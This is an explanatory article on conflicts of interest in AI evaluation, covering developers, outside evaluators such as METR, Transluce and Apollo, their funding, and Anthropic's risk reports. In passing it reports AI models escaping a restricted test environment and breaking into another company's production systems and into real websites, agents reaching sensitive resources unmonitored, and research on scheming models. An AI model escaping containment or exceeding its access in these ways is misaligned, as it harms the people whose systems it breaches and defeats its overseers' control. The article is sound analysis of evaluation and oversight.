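# Conflicts of interest in AI evaluation: developers, outside evaluators and government institutes

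## What is a conflict of interest in AI evaluation, and who evaluates AI?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. The companies that build the models run these tests, as do outside firms and nonprofits, government institutes, and academics or journalists working on their own. Each has an interest besides getting an accurate result. Developers have products to sell, outside evaluators have contracts to renew, government institutes have ministers to satisfy, and academics and journalists have work to publish. These are conflicts of interest, a term used in professional ethics for situations in which a second interest could sway a judgement that ought to serve another purpose.

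Conflicts of interest in AI evaluation matter mainly because the people who rely on the results can seldom repeat the tests. Buyers use scores as a proxy for abilities they cannot measure, and they have to trust whoever reports those scores. This makes an AI model what economists call a credence good, as Dave, Truong and colleagues point out in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).

### Evaluations and the decisions that rest on them

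In the simplest case, an evaluator gives a model a set of tasks and scores the answers. Testers might ask it to find a flaw in a piece of software, put it in a situation where lying would help it finish a job, or try to persuade it to explain how to make a weapon after it has refused. Evaluators must decide which tasks to set, how many attempts to allow, which answers count as a pass, and what to report. A model that fails a dangerous task on one careless attempt may pass after a week's work by someone who wants it to pass. Evaluators call that work elicitation. The word "audit" usually means something wider. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use it for a check of a company's systems, practices and safety claims that draws on non-public information.

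Most outside testing has taken place shortly before a model's release. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe the usual arrangement, in which outsiders query a version of the model remotely through an API, the kind of connection that software customers also use. There are good reasons to continue testing after release. Companies keep adjusting the model and the software around it, and users find new uses for it, so an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as Brundage and colleagues warn. The risk also depends on how the model is used. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, give the example of one model that both drafts emails and screens job applicants, where perhaps only the screening needs an outside check.

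Developers also use their models internally, often before anyone else can. In July and August 2026, outside evaluators investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped a restricted test environment and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. An evaluation done only at release would come too late to prevent this kind of accident.

Important decisions depend on evaluation results. Developers use them to decide whether to release a model. According to Dave and colleagues, funders move capital toward high scorers, and regulators, who cannot observe a model's abilities directly, act on public results and incident reports. Some insurers refuse to cover harm from AI, partly because they lack good data on the risks. Courts may soon rely on evaluations too. Under a pilot that Connecticut enacted in May 2026, a company whose system passes an approved outside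 check can cite that as supporting evidence in a civil case.

### Primary and secondary interests

A conflict of interest exists when circumstances create a substantial risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgement about a primary one. This is the standard account, which the political philosopher Dennis Thompson developed for medicine in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993) and restated in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (2009). The primary interest is the purpose of the professional activity, such as the welfare of patients or the soundness of research. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends, and Harvard's Ash Center adds future jobs and the welfare of relatives. In AI evaluation, the primary interest is an accurate account of the model for the people who will rely on it.

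Thompson regards most secondary interests as legitimate, even desirable, within limits. They become objectionable when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision. Thompson says money is not necessarily more corrupting than friendship or ambition, but rules focus on it because it is easier to measure and regulate.

The definition concerns a person's circumstances, not their motives, so finding a conflict is "a judgment about the situation and not about the professional", in the words of the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*. People who are told they have a conflict often object. Some say that money would never sway them. Thompson replies that outsiders can almost never establish what influenced a decision, that the decision maker may not know either, and that a serious attempt to find out would intrude on many people's privacy.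 Others say that critics should judge the work and ignore its funding, but most of the people the work affects lack the skill to judge it, and experts may not examine it until after the damage is done.

How well this second reply applies to AI depends on the test. If the questions are public and the model is on sale, a sceptic can rerun the test, so the tester's finances matter less. If the test used an unreleased version of the model and confidential logs, even an expert must mostly trust the tester.

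A conflict of obligation, as the National Academies call it, is a clash between two duties that belong to the same job. It can resemble a conflict of interest, but neither duty brings a private advantage. For example, an evaluator who finds a reliable way past a model's safeguards has a duty to inform the public and a duty not to show criminals how to do it. The distinction matters because a developer may cite security to cut a passage from a report when the passage is merely embarrassing.

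Conflicts also vary in severity, which Thompson measures by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it would do. The likelihood rises with the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the professional's discretion. The harm depends on the value of the primary interest, how far the consequences reach, and whether anyone independent reviews the decision. Several of these factors make conflicts in AI evaluation more severe. The methods are new, so testers have a lot of discretion. A popular model reaches a very large number of people, and often no second team has the access to check the first team's work.

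### Independence in fact and in appearance

Auditors approach the same problem by defining two kinds of independence. GAO's *Independence*, part of the auditing standards of the US Government Accountability Office, distinguishes independence of mind from independence in appearance. Auditors have independence of mind, also called independence in fact, when no outside influence compromises their judgement. They have independence in appearance when no circumstances would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to conclude that something had compromised their judgement. According to IFAC's *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a guide to the international accountants' code, auditors must have an honest state of mind, and an impartial observer must also be able to see them as independent.

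Independence in fact can exist without the appearance of independence, and vice versa. A tester who owns shares in a developer and still writes a damning report is independent in fact but does not appear to be. A tester with no financial tie may appear independent but not be, if they have an undisclosed close friend on the team that built the model.

Thompson objects to the phrase "appearance of a conflict", but this objection is compatible with the auditors' terms. Thompson argues that every conflict of interest is a matter of appearances, because people who cannot see motives have to identify it from the outside. Calling a conflict "merely apparent" suggests that it is harmless until someone proves that it biased a judgement, and by then the problem is called something else, such as misconduct or bribery. In the auditors' terms, a conflict of interest is a failure of independence in appearance,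 whether or not independence in fact has survived. Both Thompson and the auditors appeal to a reasonable person who knows the relevant facts, which rules out charges based on rumour.

### The four positions

A developer wants to know whether its model is safe, but it also wants to sell the model before rivals sell theirs. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest and describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a model early to meet a launch date. Similarly, GAO considers it a threat to independence in itself when an audit team sits in the reporting line of the people it audits. The developer has full access to the model, including training data, internal logs and versions without safeguards. Customers, investors, regulators and courts can punish the developer, but they often rely on information it chose to release. Developers still do most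 of the testing they report, including 68% of the evaluations that *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced in their published reports on their models.

A third-party evaluator, such as the research nonprofit METR, wants to produce accurate findings and be known for them, but it also needs enough money and access to keep working. It usually sees only what the developer agrees to show. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, the first arrangement of its kind. A developer can punish an unwelcome evaluator by not inviting it back.

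A government institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), exists to inform the state and protect the public. Many governments also want their economies to adopt AI. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together nine countries and the European Union, and its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists trust and "confident adoption" among its aims. The British and American institutes have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. An institute's government can punish it by cutting its budget or rewriting its mandate.

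Independent researchers want publications and recognition, and those who make benchmarks want them widely used. Without an agreement with the developer, they generally see only what any customer sees. The developer can close their accounts or threaten legal action, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts these risks among the obstacles to outside scrutiny. Speakers at an October 2024 workshop were already asking for legal protection (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024).

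Evaluators with more access to a model generally have less credibility. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of an AI accountability report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, considered this trade-off early on. It acknowledged that companies had better access to the relevant material and that their internal methods were more mature at the time. But it judged self-assessment unlikely to be enough, because a company may be more lenient with itself than an outsider would be, other industries had found outside checks necessary, and public trust in the results depends on independence. Industry groups had warned NTIA that companies would test less thoroughly if they had to publish their internal assessments. This is a plausible argument against forced publication, but hardly one against outside testing. Outside tests could provide the public evidence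 while internal tests stay candid.

Developers accept part of this case. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments add methodological independence and expertise "where appropriate". Charnock and colleagues found similar qualifiers in the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such wording lets developers decide when outside testing is appropriate.

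### Channels of influence

GAO sorts threats to an auditor's independence into categories, and most of them have a close counterpart in AI evaluation.

| Channel | How it can bend an evaluation | Nearest GAO category |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The evaluator lives on the developer's fees and hopes for another contract | Self-interest |
| Equity | The tester owns shares that gain value if the model does well | Self-interest |
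| Access | The developer sets the model version, the information and the number of days | Undue influence |
| Control of publication | The developer can cut passages from a report or stop it from appearing | Undue influence |
| Employment | The tester wants a job at the developer, or recently left one | Self-interest, self-review |
| Personal ties | The tester's partner, relative or close friend works for the developer | Familiarity |
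| Beliefs | The tester has firm views on how dangerous AI is and reads unclear results accordingly | Bias |
| Political mandate | A government wants findings that suit its industrial or foreign policy | Undue influence, bias |

Payment, shares and friendships affect an evaluator's judgement. Limits on access and publication can distort the public record even when that judgement is perfect. An honest evaluator with four days and half the documents will miss things, and readers never see findings that someone else deleted. Access can also affect judgement if the evaluator softens a finding to avoid losing access.

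Influence can also work against the developer. An organisation that raises money by warning about AI has a secondary interest in alarming results, and a government may want a foreign company's model to look bad. GAO tells auditors to consider threats to their independence together as well as one by one. That seems right for AI evaluation, since a former employee of a developer may still own shares in the company, have friends there and agree with its outlook.

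### Disclosure, recusal and prohibition

Disclosure means telling the people who rely on a judgement about the interests behind it. To be useful, it has to show how serious the conflict is, including how much money is involved, for how long, and how much discretion the tester has. Thompson considers disclosure often necessary but usually insufficient, because readers may not know how to interpret the information or may have no other source to turn to. It can even make them more trusting when they should be wary.

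Recusal means that a person with a conflict of interest takes no part in the judgement it affects, while the work goes on. GAO lists removing an auditor from a team among its standard safeguards. GAO's *Updating Government Auditing Standards* reports that the agency asks its own staff to attest to their independence every two weeks, so that it learns of problems in time. Recusal can also be partial. Thompson would let a researcher who holds the patent on a drug advise on the dosage but not lead the trial. Recusal suits individuals better than organisations. An evaluation firm can take one shareholder off a project, but if the whole firm depends on the developer's fees, any colleague who takes over has the same conflict.

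Some rules ban the arrangement altogether. The international accountants' code, for example, bars auditors from holding a financial interest in a company they audit, on the ground that no safeguard would reduce the threat enough. A ban still requires some disclosure, at least to a person in authority, because nobody can enforce it against hidden interests.

Thompson divides responses to a conflict of interest into disclosure, management and prohibition. Recusal counts as management or prohibition, depending on how complete it is. Management includes measures such as selling the shares or setting up an independent oversight body, and Thompson warns that without sustained, independent oversight it becomes mere permission. The stricter responses can exclude people whose knowledge the work needs, such as the inventor of a treatment who could help design its first trial. Similarly, a ban on developers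 testing their own models would exclude the engineers who know those models best.

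## How can a developer's interests shape the tests it runs on its own models?

A developer that tests its own model picks the tests, decides how hard to push the model, chooses the settings and the rival models for comparison, sets the score that would count as dangerous, and decides which results to release and when. Each choice can bias the overall impression even if every published statement is true. This can happen without bad faith, because a team that gets the score it hoped for has less reason to rerun the test than a team that gets a disappointing one.

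### The direction of the bias

Developers have a commercial interest in high scores on general abilities such as coding and mathematics, which help to sell a model. They also gain from high scores on alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour fits what its developer intended, and from low scores on dangerous abilities such as hacking, which can delay a release. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

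Some skills are both useful and dangerous. A model that can do a research engineer's work is valuable to customers, but it could also speed up the development of its successors so much that nobody could check them properly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, described models' scores on a test of fixing real software bugs rising from low single digits to the top of the scale within two years. Two months later, in a report on catastrophic risks, Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The first claim appeals to customers and the second reassures regulators, although both can be true.

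Alarming results can also help a developer's reputation. They make its model look powerful, and a company known for caution may earn credit by publishing its model's bad behaviour. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Evidence of rapid acceleration supports that call. Readers therefore cannot correct for a developer's interests by assuming its results are all biased in the same direction.

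### Tests, effort and settings

Two tests of the same model can give quite different impressions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered an unreleased system called Model 2. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. On CoBench, which tests how well a model diagnoses problems that Anthropic had already solved internally, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for the company's Mythos 5 model. The AI commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not give it a wide range of general skills. Anthropic published both figures, but a developer could have used the first alone to play the model down or the second alone to talk it up.

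A developer also chooses the tasks in its tests. Anthropic left out of CoBench the problems that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could solve reliably. This makes sense for comparing strong models, but it lowers the scores, so Model 2's score of 62.8% understates the share of all such problems it can handle. Anthropic also decided that a score of about 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research staff. Outsiders have little basis for judging whether that threshold should be 85% or 70%.

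A developer may also put more effort into some tests than others. A company entering a coding benchmark has an incentive to try many prompts, supply good tools and let the model work for hours. When the same company checks whether its model can help with a weapon, it may stop after a modest attempt fails. Even if it reports both results accurately, the model can look more useful and less dangerous than it would have if both tests had received equal effort.

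Test settings include the version of the model, the time it has to think and the number of attempts it gets. A developer can run its own model at the most expensive setting and compare it with a rival's score from a cheaper one. It can also use different models for different tests. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recounts an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the company's Llama 4 team had done this and that the results "were fudged a little bit". In such a case, every score could be genuine even though no single model produced them all. Developers can be similarly selective on public leaderboards when they are allowed to enter many private variants and publish only the best.

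### The best of ten runs

A developer can raise a model's reported benchmark score just by running the test several times and reporting the best result. Suppose a model's true average is 70 points, and its scores on repeated runs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. The expected best score from ten independent runs is about 73, because the highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which here is about 3.1 points.

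The best run will almost never understate the model's ability, since it falls below 70 only if all ten runs do, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. If a rival with an equally good model runs the test once, the developer's best run has a 10 in 11 chance of scoring higher, because each of the eleven runs is equally likely to be the highest and ten of them belong to the developer.

Picking the best of more runs inflates the score further, though each extra run adds less. The best of two is about 1.1 points too high on average, and the best of a hundred about 5. Averaging the ten runs would have given a better estimate than any single run, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. If the test measured a dangerous ability, the developer could instead publish the lowest score, which would be about 67.

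The best result is sometimes the right one to report. Attackers can try a jailbreak many times, so a developer studying misuse should want to know what the most successful attempt achieves. Readers also need to know how many attempts there were.

### Missing details and timing

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), which organised public evaluation results into a standard format, found that nearly all of them lacked the details needed to rerun the test, with the most missing from results that developers reported about their own models. Few results came from more than one source, and when they did, the sources often disagreed. The disagreement may come from honest teams using different settings rather than from cheating, but readers cannot tell which without knowing the settings.

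Developers were the only source less often for safety benchmarks (0.8%) than for general benchmarks (12.5%) or agentic ones (15.1%), which test how well models carry out tasks on their own. This is somewhat reassuring about safety, but only for tests that outsiders can run. Nobody outside Anthropic can check a CoBench score for a model that Anthropic does not share.

Timing also affects scrutiny. When a developer publishes its results on the day it releases a model, they get most of their attention before anyone else has tested it. The developer can also choose when the public learns that an unreleased model exists. Anthropic's August report had a cut-off date of July 15, and the most detailed outside review of its section on automated research appeared on November 5.

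### The February survey

Anthropic publishes these risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for dealing with catastrophic risks. The February 2026 report was the first under version 3 of the policy. One section covers automated R&D, the danger that AI will take over research and development, including the development of AI itself. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of this kind of catastrophe, because Opus 4.6 could not easily replace even the company's entry-level researchers.

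Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gave thin support for its conclusion that the risk from automated R&D was very low. Opus 4.6 scored too close to the top on most of the company's autonomy tests for them to show much, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, an outside assessment published in May 2026, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, although METR agreed that the risk was very low.

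The central question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%, so all sixteen could have chosen it while believing the odds were almost even. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

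The survey's wording also leaned towards low estimates of the model's capabilities. Its title named ASL-4, a stricter safety level in Anthropic's policy, and its first lines told staff that their answers would help to rule that level in or out. The table with the main question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this could anchor people towards understating what the model could do.

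Five of the sixteen first gave an answer above the lowest one. Anthropic contacted those five and wrote that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That may well be true, but a company that rechecks only the inconvenient answers will correct errors only in one direction. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

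Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, so an accurate summary would have been fifteen answers below 50% and one missing. METR treated this as a significant problem in its original review but dropped it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

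METR classed the framing, the follow-ups and the small sample as minor flaws. It was more troubled by the coarse answers and by the use of staff opinion at all, because its own trials on programmers' productivity had made it doubt that people can judge how much AI affects their work. It also found a gap in the argument, since AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing every researcher, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

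METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on the February evidence alone. It agreed because of its own test results and because Opus 4.6 had been on sale for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. That track record did not exist when Anthropic first reached its conclusion. Anthropic seems to have been right about the risk, but its published argument could not have shown that at the time.

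### The August report in public and in private

By August, the company's hardest tests were also becoming less useful. According to Axios, Anthropic said it was less confident about Model 2 than in earlier reports because its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". When a test stops working, the developer has to rely on judgement instead, which gives a secondary interest more room to influence the result.

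Anthropic had also changed its threshold for automated AI research since February. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the two conditions in the version of the policy that Anthropic lists as effective from July 8, a week before the report's cut-off date. Capabilities must improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work, and the acceleration must plausibly come from AI rather than extra computing power or other inputs. Anthropic describes this threshold as a potential early warning and does not treat crossing it as proof that the danger has arrived.

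Crossing the threshold would still be costly for Anthropic, whose policy lists measures it plans to complete by then, including ambitious security projects and logs of all critical AI development. The definition also leaves a lot to judgement. If scores rose by 10 points a year on average before AI began to help, but by 12 points a year in the best stretch, a new rate of 20 points a year would double the average but not the best stretch. Whether the threshold has been crossed would then depend on which baseline is used.

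Mowshowitz found the new wording harder to parse but acceptable. He also expects that any leading developer whose model crossed a line harmlessly would change the line or find another way to ignore the event. The dates show that Anthropic can write, revise and apply the rule within the same few months, but not that it moved its threshold to avoid crossing it.

In its public August report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR thought it would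 have been more informative to describe the result as roughly 2 than as below 2.

The public sentence was not false, since Anthropic did think the true figure was probably below 2, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how unsure the company was. Readers needed those two facts most because the threshold was exactly 2.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the models covered by the report, those up to July 15, posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. This disagreement is narrower than the one over the February report, because it concerns whether the models had crossed that threshold, and both sides accept that crossing it would not have meant a catastrophe was near.

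METR based this on an investigation inside Anthropic, described in its companion paper, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team judged that, by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. It attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, again with a lot of uncertainty.

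The benchmark part of this estimate shows how far reasonable choices can move a number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the range:

| Choice of data or method | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models only, main analysis | 1.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Alternative methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

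METR offered two explanations for why the figure was lower when all developers were included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Adding recent unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A developer that wanted a figure above or below 2 could have found a defensible method that produced it.

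Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This is a serious reason, since the concern is that AI progress could become too fast. But a company protecting its commercial lead would give the same reason and delete much the same material.

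Anthropic used different language with investors. According to Cotra, it said in a securities filing the same week as METR's review that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted version. She personally thinks Anthropic has already met the threshold.

### The case for self-testing

Developers still have to test their own models, because nobody else knows as much about how a model works or what went into its training. Some of what an evaluator needs to know exists only inside the company. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it relied on OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the measured abilities were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

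Developers also have access to models that outsiders may never see. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, so only Anthropic or someone it invited could assess the model before its internal use. Outside review can also be too slow. METR began its official review of the February report on March 6 and shared its final drafts with Anthropic on April 27. Even a flawed internal check is better than none for a developer that must decide this week whether to give its engineers a new model.

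Self-testing can also produce unflattering results. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained on misaligned behaviour during a production run and had let unmonitored agents reach sensitive resources. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of AI companies' safety arguments, had expected mistakes at least as bad but had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all. He adds that this assumes the company did not omit the worst ones.

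Anthropic published its own model's criticism of the report. Claude's review first acknowledged that a Claude model was assessing Anthropic's view of Claude models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the review then called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair. This is decent evidence of Anthropic's candour but weak evidence of the review's independence, because Anthropic trained the model and decided to publish the review.

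Finally, a developer has a lot to lose if someone catches it lying. Customers may leave, employees may go to the press, and investors may sue over a misleading filing. These risks probably deter fabrication, but they are less effective against selective reporting, because someone first has to learn about the nine runs the company did not publish. They also do nothing about problems the developer has missed. Anthropic ran evaluations in which its models had unintended access to the internet and broke into real websites, and it did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

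### What system cards disclose about the testers

Most readers would look in a system card to find out who tested a model. Developers run most of the tests they report, so an outside evaluator's name on a result stands out, but it does not show where the evidence came from.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a summary of an evaluation by METR. The evaluation drew mainly on material from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, together with background information about earlier models. METR (2026) also ran a small number of its own tests during 10 business days of access to the model. The summary discloses all this, but someone who saw only METR's name might assume that METR had measured everything itself.

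OpenAI's checklist for GPT-5 raises the same issue. When an outside evaluator relies on the developer's answers, the result is partly independent judgement and partly the developer's own account. A useful card would therefore list, for each result, who designed the test, who ran it, who supplied the data and how many runs there were.

A card may also leave it unclear who wrote its text. METR republished its Mythos 5.1 summary with a note on independence, in which it explained that the work was unpaid and that it wrote the first draft. Anthropic could then review and edit the text before METR approved the final version, which does not show which sentences changed.

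## Who pays outside evaluators?

Outside evaluators get money from foundations, wealthy individuals, governments, developers' employees and sometimes developers themselves. Any of these funders can stop paying, so an evaluator always has some reason to consider how a funder will react to a finding. That reason is stronger when the funder stands to gain or lose from the result, and when the money would be hard to replace.

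### The funding map

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it, and then to that organisation's funders. Developers ran about 353 of the 519 evaluations (68%). Other organisations ran the remaining 166 or so, just over two per card.

Several developers use the same outside evaluators, and some developers fund evaluators that help test their models. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described the field as a few government agencies and a small number of specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. In a field this small, one evaluator's bias can affect several companies' system cards. The evaluators also have few developers to work with, so a developer they fall out with is hard to replace.

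The paper also found that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources funds outside testing, and that this funding is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. Some concentration would appear even if funders were picked at random. Suppose each of 20 grants comes from one of 20 possible funders, chosen at random. On average, about seven funders will make no grant at all, while a few will make two or three and would seem to dominate.

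Ruling out chance does not show that the funders coordinate or pressure anyone. Perhaps few philanthropists care about AI testing, and those who do support the same well-known groups. Concentrated funding still makes evaluators more dependent on each funder, because one that loses a major funder has few others to ask.

The map includes only what evaluators and funders disclose. Undisclosed payments from developers could only raise the number of evaluators with developer funding, so the reported number is a minimum. Funding could be more or less concentrated than the map shows, depending on whether the undisclosed donors are the same few or many small ones. The name of a pooled fund also does not identify its contributors. Because the paper starts from system cards, it misses work published elsewhere, such as METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

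### Donations without developer money

METR has the strictest funding rule of the evaluators discussed here. It says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction. The supporters it lists include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, the Pew and Packard foundations, Schmidt Sciences, several pooled funds and the AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI.

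In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Commitments are promises to pay, often over several years, so this figure is not METR's annual income. An evaluator with several years of promised funding can risk angering people, including a developer that has offered it access on poor terms.

METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers. Tokens are the units in which companies bill the use of their models. Free use of a model in order to test that model is hardly a gift, but METR also uses the tokens for its general research and engineering, for which it would otherwise have to buy them. That is closer to a donation in kind. Whether it matters depends on how large the tokens' value is relative to METR's budget. METR could easily replace tokens worth 2% of its budget, but if they were worth 40%, a developer could do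 real damage by withdrawing them.

Philanthropic funding can also fall sharply. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls it unpredictable and too small to support a robust system of outside assessment. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article based on tax filings, reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy models under control, had revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, when its expenses were $2.9 million. The drop probably exaggerates the change in donors' support, because American nonprofits generally record a multi-year grant as revenue in the year it is promised. Even so, Redwood's assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years, and at that rate the remainder would last a little over two more years.

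Refusing developers' money protects an evaluator's independence only as long as it has enough money from other sources. If that money runs short, the evaluator might be tempted by a developer's contract that it would once have refused.

### Gifts from developers' employees

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that builds tools for studying AI models, accepts donations from employees of AI developers. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 6% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees. These donations were unrestricted, meaning the donors did not tie them to a particular use. Transluce received no money from the companies themselves. Its policy allows it to charge developers for evaluations, but as of November 2026 it had never done so.

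These gifts give neither company a formal hold over Transluce. Anthropic cannot order its employees to stop donating, and some of them may donate because they want someone to examine their employer closely. But much of an AI company employee's wealth may be in the company's shares, so a damaging report could make the donors poorer. Transluce would lose 32% of its revenue if all the Anthropic employees stopped giving, which would be more likely if the money came from one person than from fifty.

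The gifts could also tilt comparisons between companies. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms of a six-week assessment inside OpenAI. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had given Transluce about five times as much in 2025 as OpenAI's own employees had. OpenAI's defenders can cite that ratio if the report is harsh, and critics can cite the 6% if it is mild. Neither figure would prove anything about the report, but Transluce has at least published both.

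The 38% figure counts only people who worked for a developer when they donated. It would exclude an engineer who left Anthropic in May and donated in June, even if they still had their shares and their friends at the company. It also excludes investors who never worked for a developer.

Transluce and its staff are taking no payment for the OpenAI pilot, though OpenAI is covering the computing costs and providing devices and workspace. Transluce therefore has no fee to lose, but it still has to pay its staff, so in practice its donors are subsidising a check on OpenAI's models.

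### Fees and commercial firms

Some outside evaluators do paid work for developers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and builds benchmarks, lists its clients in *Support Us*. Elon Musk's company xAI hired it for model evaluations in 2025, and Anthropic hired it for a small pilot of a new benchmark in 2024. Its other clients include METR, which commissioned a software engineering benchmark, and the investor Sequoia Capital Global Equities, which commissioned research on trends in reinforcement learning.

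A list of an evaluator's paid jobs shows when each client was paying and for what. A percentage of revenue, like Transluce's, shows how much the evaluator depends on the money. A $20,000 contract is 0.2% of a $10 million income but 40% of a $50,000 one. Readers need both the list and the percentage to judge a conflict of interest.

Who pays matters more when the assignment is large. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a plan for six people from Apollo to work inside OpenAI for four months, a total of two person-years. The two organisations have worked together before, including on tests of training meant to stop models from scheming, or secretly working against their developers' intentions. A developer that pays for work on this scale becomes a major client of the evaluator, while an evaluator that covers the cost itself has to find the money elsewhere.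 Readers of the eventual reports will need to know who paid.

Apollo also promotes its own product, Watcher. An evaluator with something to sell may want the companies it tests as customers, even if it charges nothing for the tests. In a notorious precedent from accounting, Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million in 2000 from Enron, an energy company it audited, and more than half of that was for work other than the audit. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding debts that Andersen had failed to expose.

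Legislators may make paid work much more common. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" for an independent audit of their compliance. Retaining an auditor ordinarily means hiring one. Such a requirement gives auditors a steady income, which philanthropy has not done, but the income comes from the companies they judge.

### Goodfire

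Goodfire is a start-up that studies interpretability, or what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. It has financial ties, some confirmed and some only reported, to two competing developers.

Anthropic invested in Goodfire's Series A funding round in April 2025, according to a company announcement. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as organisations that would "independently evaluate" its models and safeguards.

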